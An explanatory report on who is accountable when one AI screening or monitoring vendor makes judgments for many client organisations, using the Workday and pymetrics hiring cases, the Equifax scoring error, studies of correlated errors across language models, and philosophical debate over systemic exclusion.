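# Accountability when one AI monitoring vendor makes judgments for many client organisations

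## What does it mean for one vendor to judge people for many organisations?

Many employers, landlords, shops, schools, online platforms and companies that run AI agents (software that carries out tasks with little supervision) pay an outside company, the vendor, to watch or screen people for them. The vendor's system examines a person or an action and returns a judgment such as a score, an alert or a watchlist match. An adverse judgment is called a flag, and the organisation that receives it and acts on it is the client. When a vendor has thousands of clients, the same person may apply to, shop at or work for several of them and meet the same judgment each time. *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2022), a German paper on who is to blame when algorithms err, distinguishes "retail" bias, such as one official's prejudice, which affects only the people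 that official deals with, from the "wholesale" bias of an automated system, which can affect orders of magnitude more.

Derek Mobley, an American job applicant over forty, has applied since 2017 for more than 100 positions at companies that use the screening features of Workday, a vendor of personnel software, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). He alleges that he was rejected every time and that Workday's AI discriminates by age, race and disability. Workday told the court that 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its software in the relevant period, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

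In filings of November 2026, Workday replied that it is a software vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge", and that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. It also argues that the applicants report the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed AI features as from nearly 500 that had not, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). If that is right, many of these applicants applied through the same software at each employer without being subject to the same judgment. The court has not decided the point, and a hearing is due in March 2027.

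### Why organisations buy monitoring

The most obvious reason organisations use such a vendor is the volume of applications. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied pymetrics, a vendor that scores job applicants on how they play online games, and found that each position drew an average of 2,404 applications. They consider it infeasible for people to review that many. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Bana acknowledges that AI makes hiring faster and cheaper, but says it has drawbacks that somebody has to measure.

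Expertise is another reason to use a shared vendor. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) attributes the division of AI work among companies to the ordinary gains from specialisation. A company that does one thing for many customers becomes better at it than each customer would. A supermarket chain has little reason to employ its own machine-learning engineers if it can rent a system built by someone else.

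A vendor can also see across its clients, which no single client can do. A shop knows only what happened on its own premises, and an employer has little data on people other than its own staff. To build a model for a client, pymetrics compared the client's employees with random profiles from its own database, a pool that one employer would struggle to assemble. This wider view is an advantage, but it can also spread a mistake from one client to others.

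It is less certain whether the purchase improves decisions. *Are workplace personality tests fair?*, an older Wall Street Journal report by Weber and Dwoskin, found that employers' experiences differed. Xerox said that tests had reduced turnover in customer-service jobs. Whole Foods dropped its tests in 2007 after managers noticed that people who passed sometimes lacked basic food-preparation skills. From the pymetrics research, Bana has the impression that firms are often not fully aware of how their filters affect the applicant pool, and that buyers tend to accept a vendor's audit without questioning it.

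### The path of a flag

The pymetrics records, which run from 2018 to 2022, allow an unusually close look at how a flag comes about.

The vendor first collects data from applicants through 16 games it designed to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. Each applicant plays 12 or all 16 of them. Applicants have no say in what the games measure, and the vendor keeps the results.

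The vendor then trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in the vendor's database. The client picks these employees, and according to Bommasani and colleagues, this choice is the main way an employer shapes the result. If the client picks from a narrow workforce, the model learns from a narrow set of examples of a good candidate.

For each application, the model produces a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a recommendation. The researchers used 0.5, the threshold the vendor recommended. An applicant who scores 0.51 gets "recommend" and one who scores 0.49 gets "do not recommend", although their scores are nearly the same. The vendor and its clients share control over this step. The vendor supplies the usual threshold, but some clients prefer red, yellow and green bands, and others divide applicants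 into five tiers.

The client then decides how to act on the output. Formally, the employer is free to interview anyone, but the average position had a "do not recommend" rate of about 42%, and a hiring manager was unlikely to look further at those applications. Workday likewise says its customers may "enable, disable, use, or ignore" its features. That freedom matters only if someone at the client has the time and information to disagree with the output. The client's staff can also make their own errors. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes a case in which supermarket staff approached the wrong man after the vendor Facewatch sent an alert about someone else.

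Appeal is the last step, and often nobody clearly controls it. Kyle Behm, an engineering student with bipolar disorder, applied for hourly jobs at seven American companies in 2012, and all of them refused him. Weber and Dwoskin report that an employee of the supermarket chain Kroger told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. The pet-shop chain PetSmart, another of the seven, used a test from the same vendor. Behm's father raised the matter with all seven employers. Most denied culpability but suggested they could find Kyle a suitable job if he agreed not to pursue legal action. Father and son instead filed discrimination charges with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Even a successful complaint to Kroger would have addressed only Kroger's use of the test.

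Knowledge is also split along this path. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes the split in AI hiring. Vendors design the algorithms but see little of how each client uses them. Clients choose the vendor and the configuration but cannot inspect the algorithm. Applicants may complain, but they lack access to the scoring methods and filtering criteria they would need to argue their case. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes the lack of communication between companies mostly to commercial confidentiality. It also describes a harder problem, which is that some risks arise only from the combination of what several companies built, so none of them may know about the risk until somebody uses the finished system.

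### What the clients have in common

Two clients of the same vendor may share much or very little, and what they share determines how a mistake spreads and who can correct it.

Client organisations may share a model, which the vendor applies afresh to each client's cases. Although pymetrics built its models for particular clients, 42 of them screened applicants for more than one company. An applicant rejected by such a model at one company will be rejected by it at any other company that uses it. Any mistake lies in the rule that converts data into a score, so the applicant can't point to a false statement in a file. A manager at one company can overrule the score, but that doesn't change the model at the others. Only the vendor can fix the model, and the fix changes results for everyone it scores, including people who never complained.

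Clients may instead share a record that follows the person. A credit bureau such as Equifax keeps a file on each borrower and sells reports from it to many lenders. A vendor that runs a watchlist of suspected shoplifters for several retailers works in much the same way. A mistake here is a wrong fact about one individual, such as a debt that belongs to a namesake. It may harm nobody else, so a vendor can have a very low overall error rate while the same error affects one person at every client. Correcting the vendor's record can in principle fix the error for every client at once, but not if clients have kept their own copies. The error also stays in the vendor's record if the person persuades one client of the mistake and the vendor never hears of it.

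Clients also share categories and default settings, meaning the labels, rules and thresholds that apply unless a client changes them. One Workday feature compares an application with the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Customers can switch the feature on or off. An applicant rated "low" may have no factual error to correct, only a disagreement about where "fair" ought to end, which evidence alone cannot settle. Each client can choose not to rely on the label without waiting for the vendor, but that doesn't help the applicant at the next company.

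A single vendor can combine these. Twelve of the pymetrics games were the same for every position, and the vendor reused an applicant's stored results for any further application within 330 days. If someone played badly one evening, other employers they applied to during that period would therefore judge them on the same results, even if each employer had its own model. Replacing one employer's model would not help that person much, but letting them play again might.

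### What accountability means

Vendor and client will both readily call themselves accountable, so the word needs a stricter definition. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, and much later work on algorithms has adopted this definition. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, an auditor, a parliament or a journalist. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, but they must be possible. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a term of praise for organisations that behave openly and fairly.

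The definition excludes several things that vendors and clients may offer instead of accountability. Publishing statistics about a model is transparency, but it is not accountability unless a particular body examines the figures and can demand an answer. A client that can reconfigure the vendor's product has control over it, but this does not involve explaining anything to anyone.

By this definition, the vendor is in a sense accountable for its flags to its clients, who can ask questions and cancel the contract. But a false positive (a flag that wrongly attributes an act or characteristic to someone) often does the client little harm. For example, an employer that rejects a flagged applicant can hire someone else and never learn of the mistake. The flagged person has good reason to ask questions but usually has no contract with the vendor, and can impose consequences only through a court,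 a regulator or the press.

Bovens also describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that an outsider cannot tell who should answer for it. Courts often avoid this problem by holding the organisation to account without working out which official did what. That works less well here because the people involved belong to two organisations, and each organisation can blame the other. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that some arrangements make accountability for AI unachievable however hard people try. It borrows the term "accountability sink" for a system in which no one can be identified as answerable. Its strongest examples involve AI agents whose operators nobody can find. A vendor and its client are both identifiable companies that a court can question and fine, so their case looks more like a failure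 to assign duties than an impossibility.

Accountability overlaps with legal liability, auditing and contestability, and is easy to confuse with them. Legal liability is a duty to pay or bear a penalty, and it can arise with little explanation. Weber and Dwoskin report that the drugstore chain CVS settled a discrimination charge over its personality test without admitting or denying wrongdoing. Auditing produces findings about a system, which lead to accountability only if somebody has to respond to them. Contestability is the flagged person's practical ability to learn of a flag, challenge it and have it corrected. A regulator could fine a vendor heavily and leave an individual's record uncorrected, and a support desk could correct the record without anyone explaining how the error arose.

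### The legal names for the parties

Different laws use different terms for the roles of vendor and client. Data-protection law, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, separates the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The EU AI Act separates the provider, which develops an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it. In hiring, according to Sharma and Molamohammadi's summary of the Act, providers must document their data and manage risks, while deployers must arrange human oversight and tell applicants about the screening. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a furnisher supplies information about a person, a consumer reporting agency assembles it into reports, and a user relies on a report to make decisions on matters such as credit, employment or housing.

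These roles depend on what a company does, so one vendor can hold several at once. A vendor that scores applicants strictly on an employer's instructions looks like a processor. If it also keeps the data and reuses it for its own purposes, it begins to look like a controller, which is accountable for more.

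## How do errors become correlated when clients share a vendor?

Errors are correlated when they fall on the same people more often than independent mistakes would. A vendor's overall error rate does not show this, because it includes no information about who was wrongly flagged.

### Ten clients that each wrongly flag 5% of people

Suppose that 100,000 innocent people each deal with the same ten clients, and that every client wrongly flags 5% of them. Each client issues 5,000 false flags, so the ten together issue 50,000, an average of half a flag per person. This total is the same however the clients reach their judgments.

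If the clients err independently, the chance that none of the ten falsely flags a given person is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60. The other 40% of people receive at least one false flag, and most of them receive exactly one. The chance of receiving all ten is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion.

Now suppose all ten clients use one vendor's model, with the same data about each person and the same threshold. The model gives all ten clients the same answer about each person, so the 5% of people it gets wrong receive ten false flags each and the other 95% receive none.

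Many real arrangements lie between these extremes. Suppose that each client follows the vendor's shared judgment in a random half of cases and otherwise makes an independent judgment, which is also wrong 5% of the time. The average chance of a false flag at each client is still 5%, but it is 52.5% for someone the vendor has wrongly flagged and 2.5% for everyone else.

| Per 100,000 innocent people | Independent errors | Half shared | Fully shared |
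|---|---|---|---|
| No false flag | 59,900 | 73,800 | 95,000 |
| At least one false flag | 40,100 | 26,200 | 5,000 |
| Five or more | 6 | 3,400 | 5,000 |
| All ten | 0 | 8 | 5,000 |
| Total false flags | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Chance of a false flag at a second client after one at the first | 5% | 29% | 100% |

In the half-shared case, 3,400 people in 100,000 receive five or more false flags, compared with six if the errors are independent. Only eight receive a false flag from every client, so counting only those people can miss most of the effect of correlation. The arithmetic can't determine whether it is worse for a few people to bear many flags or for many people to bear one.

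Errors are fully shared only when clients use the same input as well as the same model. If ten shops photograph a visitor under different lighting, a shared face-recognition model may make a mistake in one shop and not in the next. Different thresholds offer less protection than different inputs, because when two clients use the same scores, the stricter client flags everyone the more lenient one flags.

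### Rejection everywhere in the pymetrics records

The pymetrics records can be used to compare real outcomes with those expected if rejections were independent. Bommasani and colleagues analysed 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. They tested whether algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms, leads to systemic rejection, in which a person is rejected by every organisation they apply to. They counted a "do not recommend" as a rejection.

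Some positions are stricter than others, so the researchers could not use a single rejection rate as in the ten-client example. Call the share of applicants that position *j* recommends *s_j*. If the judgments are independent, someone who applies to *k* positions has this chance of receiving no recommendation at all:

P(0) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_k)

For example, an applicant to two positions that recommend 60% and 50% of people has a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% chance of rejection from both. The general formula gives the chance of exactly *t* recommendations. It adds up the probabilities of every possible set *T* of *t* successful applications:

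P(t) = Σ over all sets T of size t [ ∏ s_j for j in T × ∏ (1 − s_j) for j not in T ]

This is the Poisson-binomial distribution, which extends the binomial to trials with unequal chances. Bommasani and colleagues calculated it for the positions each person had applied to, averaged the results and compared them with what had happened. The baseline amounts to how often three strangers would all fail if one applied to firm X, one to firm Y and one to firm Z. The observed figure is how often a single person fails at all three.

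Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. This rate of systemic rejection fell more slowly as applications increased than it would have if the decisions were independent. It was above the baseline at every number of applications, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

If every position rejected the average 41.8% of applicants and the decisions were independent, the systemic rejection rate would be about 3% for people with four applications and 0.02% for people with ten. These are rough estimates, and the researchers' baseline can differ because it uses each position's actual rejection rate, for example if people who apply widely tend to choose strict positions.

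The finding for ten applications rests on few people, since only 522 applicants made exactly ten and 4% of them is about 21. The finding for four applications is firmer because 35,712 people made exactly four, and roughly 3,600 of them received no recommendation. About 84% of applicants applied only once in these records, so they could not have encountered the same vendor twice.

To explain the excess, Bommasani and colleagues point to different models that gave similar weight to the same stored game results. Reuse of the same model explains little of it, because the 42 shared models linked 142 pairs of employers but very few people applied to both employers in a pair. The pymetrics case is therefore closer to the half-shared column of the table than to the fully shared one.

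#### A comparison with separate employers

To see whether hiring produces the same pattern without a common vendor, the researchers looked at an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters. Between October 2019 and April 2021, the economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies and recorded which got callbacks. Some of these companies probably used screening software, but likely from different vendors.

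Because the experiment generally did not send identical résumés to several companies, Bommasani and colleagues grouped résumés that matched on name, race, gender and several other traits, and treated each group as one applicant. Among applicants with two applications, 58.2% received no callback, against a baseline of 57.7%. Among those with four, the figures were 28.9% and 33.3%. Across the whole dataset, they found no statistically detectable departure from independence (p = 0.69). They suggest the excess at pymetrics may be a distinctive feature of centralised algorithmic assessment.

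This comparison is weak because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, which left employers little reason to agree on who was a weak candidate. Real applicants differ in ability, so ten recruiters working independently would still tend to reject some of the same people. The excess at pymetrics may therefore reflect both a shared way of judging and real differences between applicants. Separating the two would require an independent measure of the applicants' ability, which the researchers did not have.

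#### Would applying more widely help?

An algorithm that always gives the same answer to the same input allows an experiment that would be impossible with human recruiters. Bommasani and colleagues drew 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to score them with models for jobs they had mostly never applied for. They got usable results for 939 people and 495 models.

Each of these people received recommendations from at least 52 models, about 11% of the total. Models from the same vendor therefore did not always give the same result, at least at pymetrics, which trained many of its models on different clients' employees.

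But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers ran a more realistic test. They linked each applicant to every model that had scored anyone who shared a model with that applicant, which raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then drew models at random from each person's list. The share of people without any recommendation first fell below 0.1% at 25 applications, compared with 10 if the judgments had been independent. A recommendation only places an application among those a recruiter considers, so getting an interview may take even more applications.

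### Racial disparities that disappear in the total

Pooling results across clients can also hide differences in how often each group is flagged. US employment guidance compares each group's pass rate on a selection procedure with the highest group's pass rate. Under this test, often called the four-fifths rule, the procedure shows "adverse impact" if the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant.

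Across all pymetrics applications, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, so the vendor passes comfortably. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published a pooled analysis with the same conclusion.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, leaving out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race. They found adverse impact against Black applicants at 10.6% of positions and against Asian applicants at 5.3%. These positions drew a disproportionate share of applications. About 26% of all applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact against them, and about 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one. The figures for Asian applicants were about 15% and 19%. If both groups had been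 recommended for these positions at the rate of the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have been recommended.

This doesn't show in the total because a group's good results at one position can offset its bad results at another. In the researchers' example, a vendor recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. Its overall rates for men and women could be equal, even though each employer's process would clearly favour one sex. The disparities at pymetrics arose even though the games contain no overt demographic information and the vendor tries to remove bias from each model before use.

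About 60% of applicants had no race recorded, so many positions had too few reported cases to test. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that they undercounted the disparities. Adverse impact can prompt an investigation, but it does not by itself make a procedure illegal.

Other limits apply to the whole study. The records end in 2022 and come from one vendor, whose games may behave differently from software that reads résumés. They also don't show whom the employers interviewed or hired. Most importantly, the study has no outside measure of applicants' quality or of the models' accuracy. It is good evidence that rejections were correlated, but it can't show how many were mistaken.

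### The Equifax coding error

At the credit bureau Equifax, by contrast, the vendor's output was certainly wrong. On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores for lenders. Some scoring models need the current date because a score may depend on details such as the age of a debt. After the change, these models used a fixed date instead and returned incorrect scores, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement between the state and the company. Equifax began to investigate on 22 March, fixed part of the problem on 6 April and fixed the rest on 8 April.

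The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, found in *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* that Equifax had introduced "test code" into a live scoring server. The CFPB imposed a $15 million penalty, which also covered failures in how Equifax handled consumers' disputes.

#### Who was affected, and by how much

Estimates of the damage depend heavily on what is counted. In a statement that August, Equifax (2022) wrote that most credit applicants' scores had not changed and that fewer than 300,000 people's scores had shifted by 25 points or more. It expected that only a small number might have received a different credit decision. In Pennsylvania, the company estimated that the error had lowered the scores of about 51,000 credit applicants. The estimate for New York was about 76,000, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding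 error impacting scores*.

The much larger figure of about 4 million comes from a class action. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), the class includes everyone for whom Equifax reported a score, or a data point behind a score, that differed from what it would have been without the fault. Because the class includes people whose scores barely changed, the figure is an estimate of how many people the error affected, not how many lost money.

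The fault looked different from one lender to another. A U.S. Senate letter to Equifax cites a big bank's report that 18% of applicants had wrong scores, with an average swing of 8 points. Equifax told a large auto lender that several thousand of its applicants had seen changes of 25 points or more. A small change can matter when an applicant is close to a lender's cutoff for approval or for a lower rate (ConsumerAffairs, *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors*, 2026). It may make no difference to an applicant well above the cutoff. Lenders also weigh income and existing debts, and some consult scores from more than one source. A borrower who applied to several lenders in those three weeks could therefore have had the same wrong score at each but been refused by only some of them.

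The error was hard to notice from outside. According to Equifax, it did not change the information in people's credit reports, so borrowers who checked their reports would have found nothing to dispute, and lenders saw only a plausible credit score.

#### Repair and settlement

Because the fault was in one place, a single repair corrected new scores for every lender. Equifax could also recalculate the old scores without the fault and identify the people whose scores it had changed. Class membership in the settlement depends on that analysis.

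Reversing past decisions was harder, because the lenders had made them. Equifax sent lenders updated scores and offered to reimburse those that corrected a customer's interest rate or insurance premium, but this helped a borrower only if the lender chose to reopen the file. Dozens of lenders and insurers took up the offer, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Henry Obtains $485,000 from Equifax* (2024).

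In August 2026, Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle the class action, which alleged that it had failed to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy, as the FCRA requires. Lawyers for the class called it "by far the largest" class settlement under that law, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. A federal judge in Georgia gave preliminary approval on 17 August, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). Equifax denies breaking the law, and the court has not decided which side is right, as Money Talks News' *You Could Get a Payment from Equifax’s $100M Settlement* (2026) notes.

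The Equifax settlement is not yet final. Claims were still open at the end of November (Hurley, 2026, *Deadline nears to claim payment from Equifax's $100M credit score settlement*). The claims deadline is 28 December 2026, and the final approval hearing is on 22 January 2027 (Levine, 2026, *Equifax $100M Credit Score Error Settlement*). Payments can begin only after final approval and any appeals.

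The fund comes to about $25 for each of the 4 million class members before legal fees and other costs. Claimants will receive more if many class members don't file claims. Valid claimants share the money equally, so a borrower who lost a mortgage because of the error will receive the same amount as one whose score changed by a few points without causing harm.

### Would changing vendor restore independence?

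Clients that use different models can still share errors if those models rely on the same faulty data. In the Equifax case, some lenders had built their own scores from Equifax's data, and Equifax had to send them corrected data too.

Even when the inputs are sound, models from different companies may make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this for large language models, AI systems that generate text and can also rate résumés. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University.

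For each pair of models, the study measured how often both picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Excluding the other questions keeps two good models from appearing correlated merely because both are usually right. Each Helm question has three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time, but the models agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly offer ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, against 12.7% by chance.

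Models from the same company were more alike, but the difference was surprisingly small. After accounting for other characteristics such as accuracy, a shared developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2 points on Helm. A shared base architecture, the underlying design on which developers build a model, added about 8 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across different companies and architectures. A client that switches to a more accurate model can therefore expect fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be more likely to match those at other organisations.

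These figures do not translate directly into flags, because a multiple-choice question has several wrong answers and a yes-or-no judgment about an innocent person has only one. The relevant measure for flags is how often two models are wrong about the same person. The researchers' résumé test comes closer to this. Twenty models from five companies rated 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description, and the researchers rated 450 of them by hand. They then compared how far each model's ratings departed from the human ones. For models of average accuracy from different companies, these departures had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. That is high, but some of it may be an artefact, because both models will appear to err in the same direction if the human rating is itself odd.

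#### Twenty firms with different models

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms rank the same applicants for the same job and each interviews the top quarter. If all 20 use one model, they interview the same people, and the other 75% of applicants get no interviews. If each firm chooses at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interview is 0.75 to the twentieth power, or about 0.3%.

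When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% of applicants received no interview from any of the 20 firms. Using different models instead of one shared model removed most of the exclusion, but the firms' decisions were still far from independent. The rate was somewhat higher when the firms used the latest models from each company, or different models from a single company, but in both cases it was much closer to the rate for the random mix than to the rate for one shared model.

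As with pymetrics, some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so their exclusion was not necessarily an error. The exclusion rate also does not account for the fact that each person can accept only one job, which affects who gains or loses from correlation.

#### Using a second model as a check

A client might instead keep its vendor and have another model review the flags. Kim and colleagues tested a similar arrangement by using one model's answers to mark those of others. The marking model tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often stronger for models from the same company. If two models make the same mistake about what suspicious behaviour looks like, the review will confirm some false flags and make them look better supported than they are.

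The newest models in the résumé test date from 2024 and are much older than those on sale in late 2026. The link between models' accuracy and the similarity of their errors suggests that errors may have converged further since then, but the study didn't test newer models.

Changing vendors does not guarantee a different model either. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the AI company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A client that switched from one to the other would have kept almost all of the same mistakes.

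## Is a shared vendor worse than many separate ones?

Critics of shared algorithms argue that sharing can lead organisations to make worse decisions overall, and that it is unfair to people who are rejected everywhere. Both arguments were developed with hiring in mind. The first is weaker when applied to monitoring, and the second is stronger.

### How a more accurate algorithm can lower the quality of hiring

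The complaint about quality rests on a theorem in Kleinberg and Raghavan's (2021) *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every buyer. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

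Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, who would be worth 10, 5 and 0 to whichever firm hired them. Under the Mallows model, a standard formula for imperfect rankings that the paper uses, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a factor φ:

Pr(ranking) = φ^(−number of wrongly ordered pairs) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a higher φ means a more accurate ranker. If the recruiters have φ = 2, the six possible rankings have relative weights of 8, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1. A recruiter therefore puts A first 12 times in 21, or 57% of the time. A vendor with φ = 2.2 does so 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire then depends on both firms' choices:

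| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the vendor | 6.41 | 6.19 |

Each firm does better with the vendor whatever the other firm does, so both buy from it. Each then gets 6.19, but would have got 6.21 if both had kept their recruiters. With a shared ranking, A goes unhired whenever the vendor ranks A last, which happens 12.4% of the time. With separate recruiters, the second firm makes its own assessment of anyone the first passed over, and A goes unhired 11.6% of the time.

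Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the recruiters are, some more accurate vendor will produce this result if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate in either ranking must still be better on average than the runner-up in that ranking. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but some other models do not. In the Plackett-Luce model, sharing a ranking has no effect of its own, so firms should use the best ranking available. In another model, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor.

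The losses in the paper's examples are small. With three firms and four candidates, sharing lowers the value of each firm's hire from about 0.552 to 0.551, and in another example the total falls by about 4%. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg (not Jon, the 2021 author), Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show that firms that choose freely get at least half of the best achievable total, provided no hire has negative value and each ranking is more likely to be right than wrong about any two candidates. This guarantee weakens as the rankings become systematically biased, and disappears when the bias is arbitrarily bad.

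This theorem gives little reason to oppose shared monitoring. It depends on firms competing for the same people, since the second firm cannot hire someone the first has already taken. Two shops watching for shoplifters do not compete in this way. Each shop's mistakes depend only on the system it uses, so if a shared system is more accurate at every shop than the separate ones, the total number of mistakes falls.

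### Arbitrary exclusion at scale

The complaint about fairness comes mainly from the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. In the abstract of their 2022 article, listed on PhilPeople, they argue that when many organisations use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, a person may be shut out of a broad range of opportunities. They hold that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule cannot provide, and that it is wrong even if the excluded people do not belong to any disadvantaged group. They concede that an arbitrary decision by one organisation usually does not wrong anyone. An employer that rejects applicants for using a particular font is foolish, but the applicants can go elsewhere.

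It is harder to explain why systemic exclusion is wrong. In the abstract of a USC talk, *Algorithmic Monoculture and Systemic Exclusion*, Creel acknowledges that many philosophers have called it wrong but that the reason "has not yet been established". Creel gives an answer in an unpublished manuscript, which Hedden and Raghavan (2026) summarise in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. The answer draws on contractualism, a moral theory associated with T. M. Scanlon, which asks whether the people affected by an arrangement could reasonably reject it. Creel argues that people excluded everywhere could reasonably reject a shared algorithm if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion rather than shift it to others.

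The ten-client example left open whether it is worse for a few people to bear many false flags or for many people to bear one each. Contractualists generally compare individuals' complaints and do not add them up. On that view, someone with ten false flags has a stronger complaint than anyone with one, even though the total number of flags is the same in both cases.

### The reply from a fixed number of jobs

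Hedden and Raghavan reject the exclusion argument, although Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 theorem. They first dispute Creel's view that an applicant has had an opportunity only if the algorithm passes the application on to a human. They argue that this is often worth little to someone who doesn't get the job and may never learn that the application was passed on. They grant that an interview can provide practice or encouragement, but they think what matters is who ends up employed.

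They then take an extreme case in which every firm hires strictly from one shared ranking. The first firm hires the top candidate, the next hires the runner-up, and so on until the jobs run out. With 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though sharing may change which ten.

A critic could respond that sharing an algorithm makes it more likely that all ten people left without jobs belong to the same social group, because one algorithm might well rank a group last, but 90 separate algorithms seem far less likely to all do so. Hedden and Raghavan point out that separate algorithms can exclude people without ranking them last. If each of the 90 firms has a different favourite, a person whom every algorithm ranks second still gets no job. If the rankings are effectively random, any ten people are equally likely to be left out under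 either arrangement. Sharing is riskier if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, but separate algorithms are riskier if none is.

They also think that sharing an algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and remove, because the outcomes follow directly from one ranking. When firms use separate algorithms, the outcomes depend on how the different rankings interact and on the order in which firms hire. The pymetrics records suggest that a single vendor makes discrimination easier to find only if somebody tests its results client by client, because the vendor's overall figures hid disparities at particular positions.

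The objection could instead be that a fixed ranking leaves some applicants with no chance at all. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a shared algorithm can also include randomness, and that spreading chances more widely isn't always fairer. If two applicants deserve chances of 90% and 10%, giving them 100% and 0% is closer to that than giving them 50% each. They also don't expect sharing to keep the same people out of work year after year, because a decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and recent performance.

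### What separate algorithms know

Hedden and Raghavan find the objection that separate algorithms collectively hold more information than a shared one more persuasive. They tested it by simulating a market with 1,000 candidates. When every firm relied on the same imperfect estimate of each candidate, the firms hired weaker candidates on average than when each had its own, equally accurate estimate.

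Hedden and Raghavan answer that one vendor can combine several models. In the simulation, a shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' separate estimates did best, and the separate algorithms did almost as well. The simulation favoured combining estimates because the firms' errors were independent, which they consider unrealistic. They acknowledge that a combined model may be too expensive in practice. If one firm gives applicants a personality test and another examines their social media, a central vendor would have to collect both, and the improvement may not justify the effort.

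They think the strongest objection may be a related one about learning over time. Organisations that always choose what currently looks best may never discover that they have underrated something. Separate algorithms make different choices and so try more options. In their hiring simulations, separate algorithms outperformed an ordinary shared one on this measure too, though once again, pooling the initial information removed most of the shared algorithm's disadvantage.

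Monitoring could make this problem worse. If every client refuses a flagged person, nobody sees how that person would have behaved, and the vendor gets no evidence that the flag was false. If only some clients refuse, the others may find out how the person behaves. Pooling existing data does not help, because the missing evidence is about people no client has dealt with.

### Nobody has to take a banned person's place

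The fixed-number argument works because employers have vacancies to fill. If a shared algorithm scores too many applicants badly, employers can lower the threshold until they have enough staff. A shop has no such reason to let in someone its system matches to a watchlist. All ten shops in a town can ban the same person without having to admit anyone else instead.

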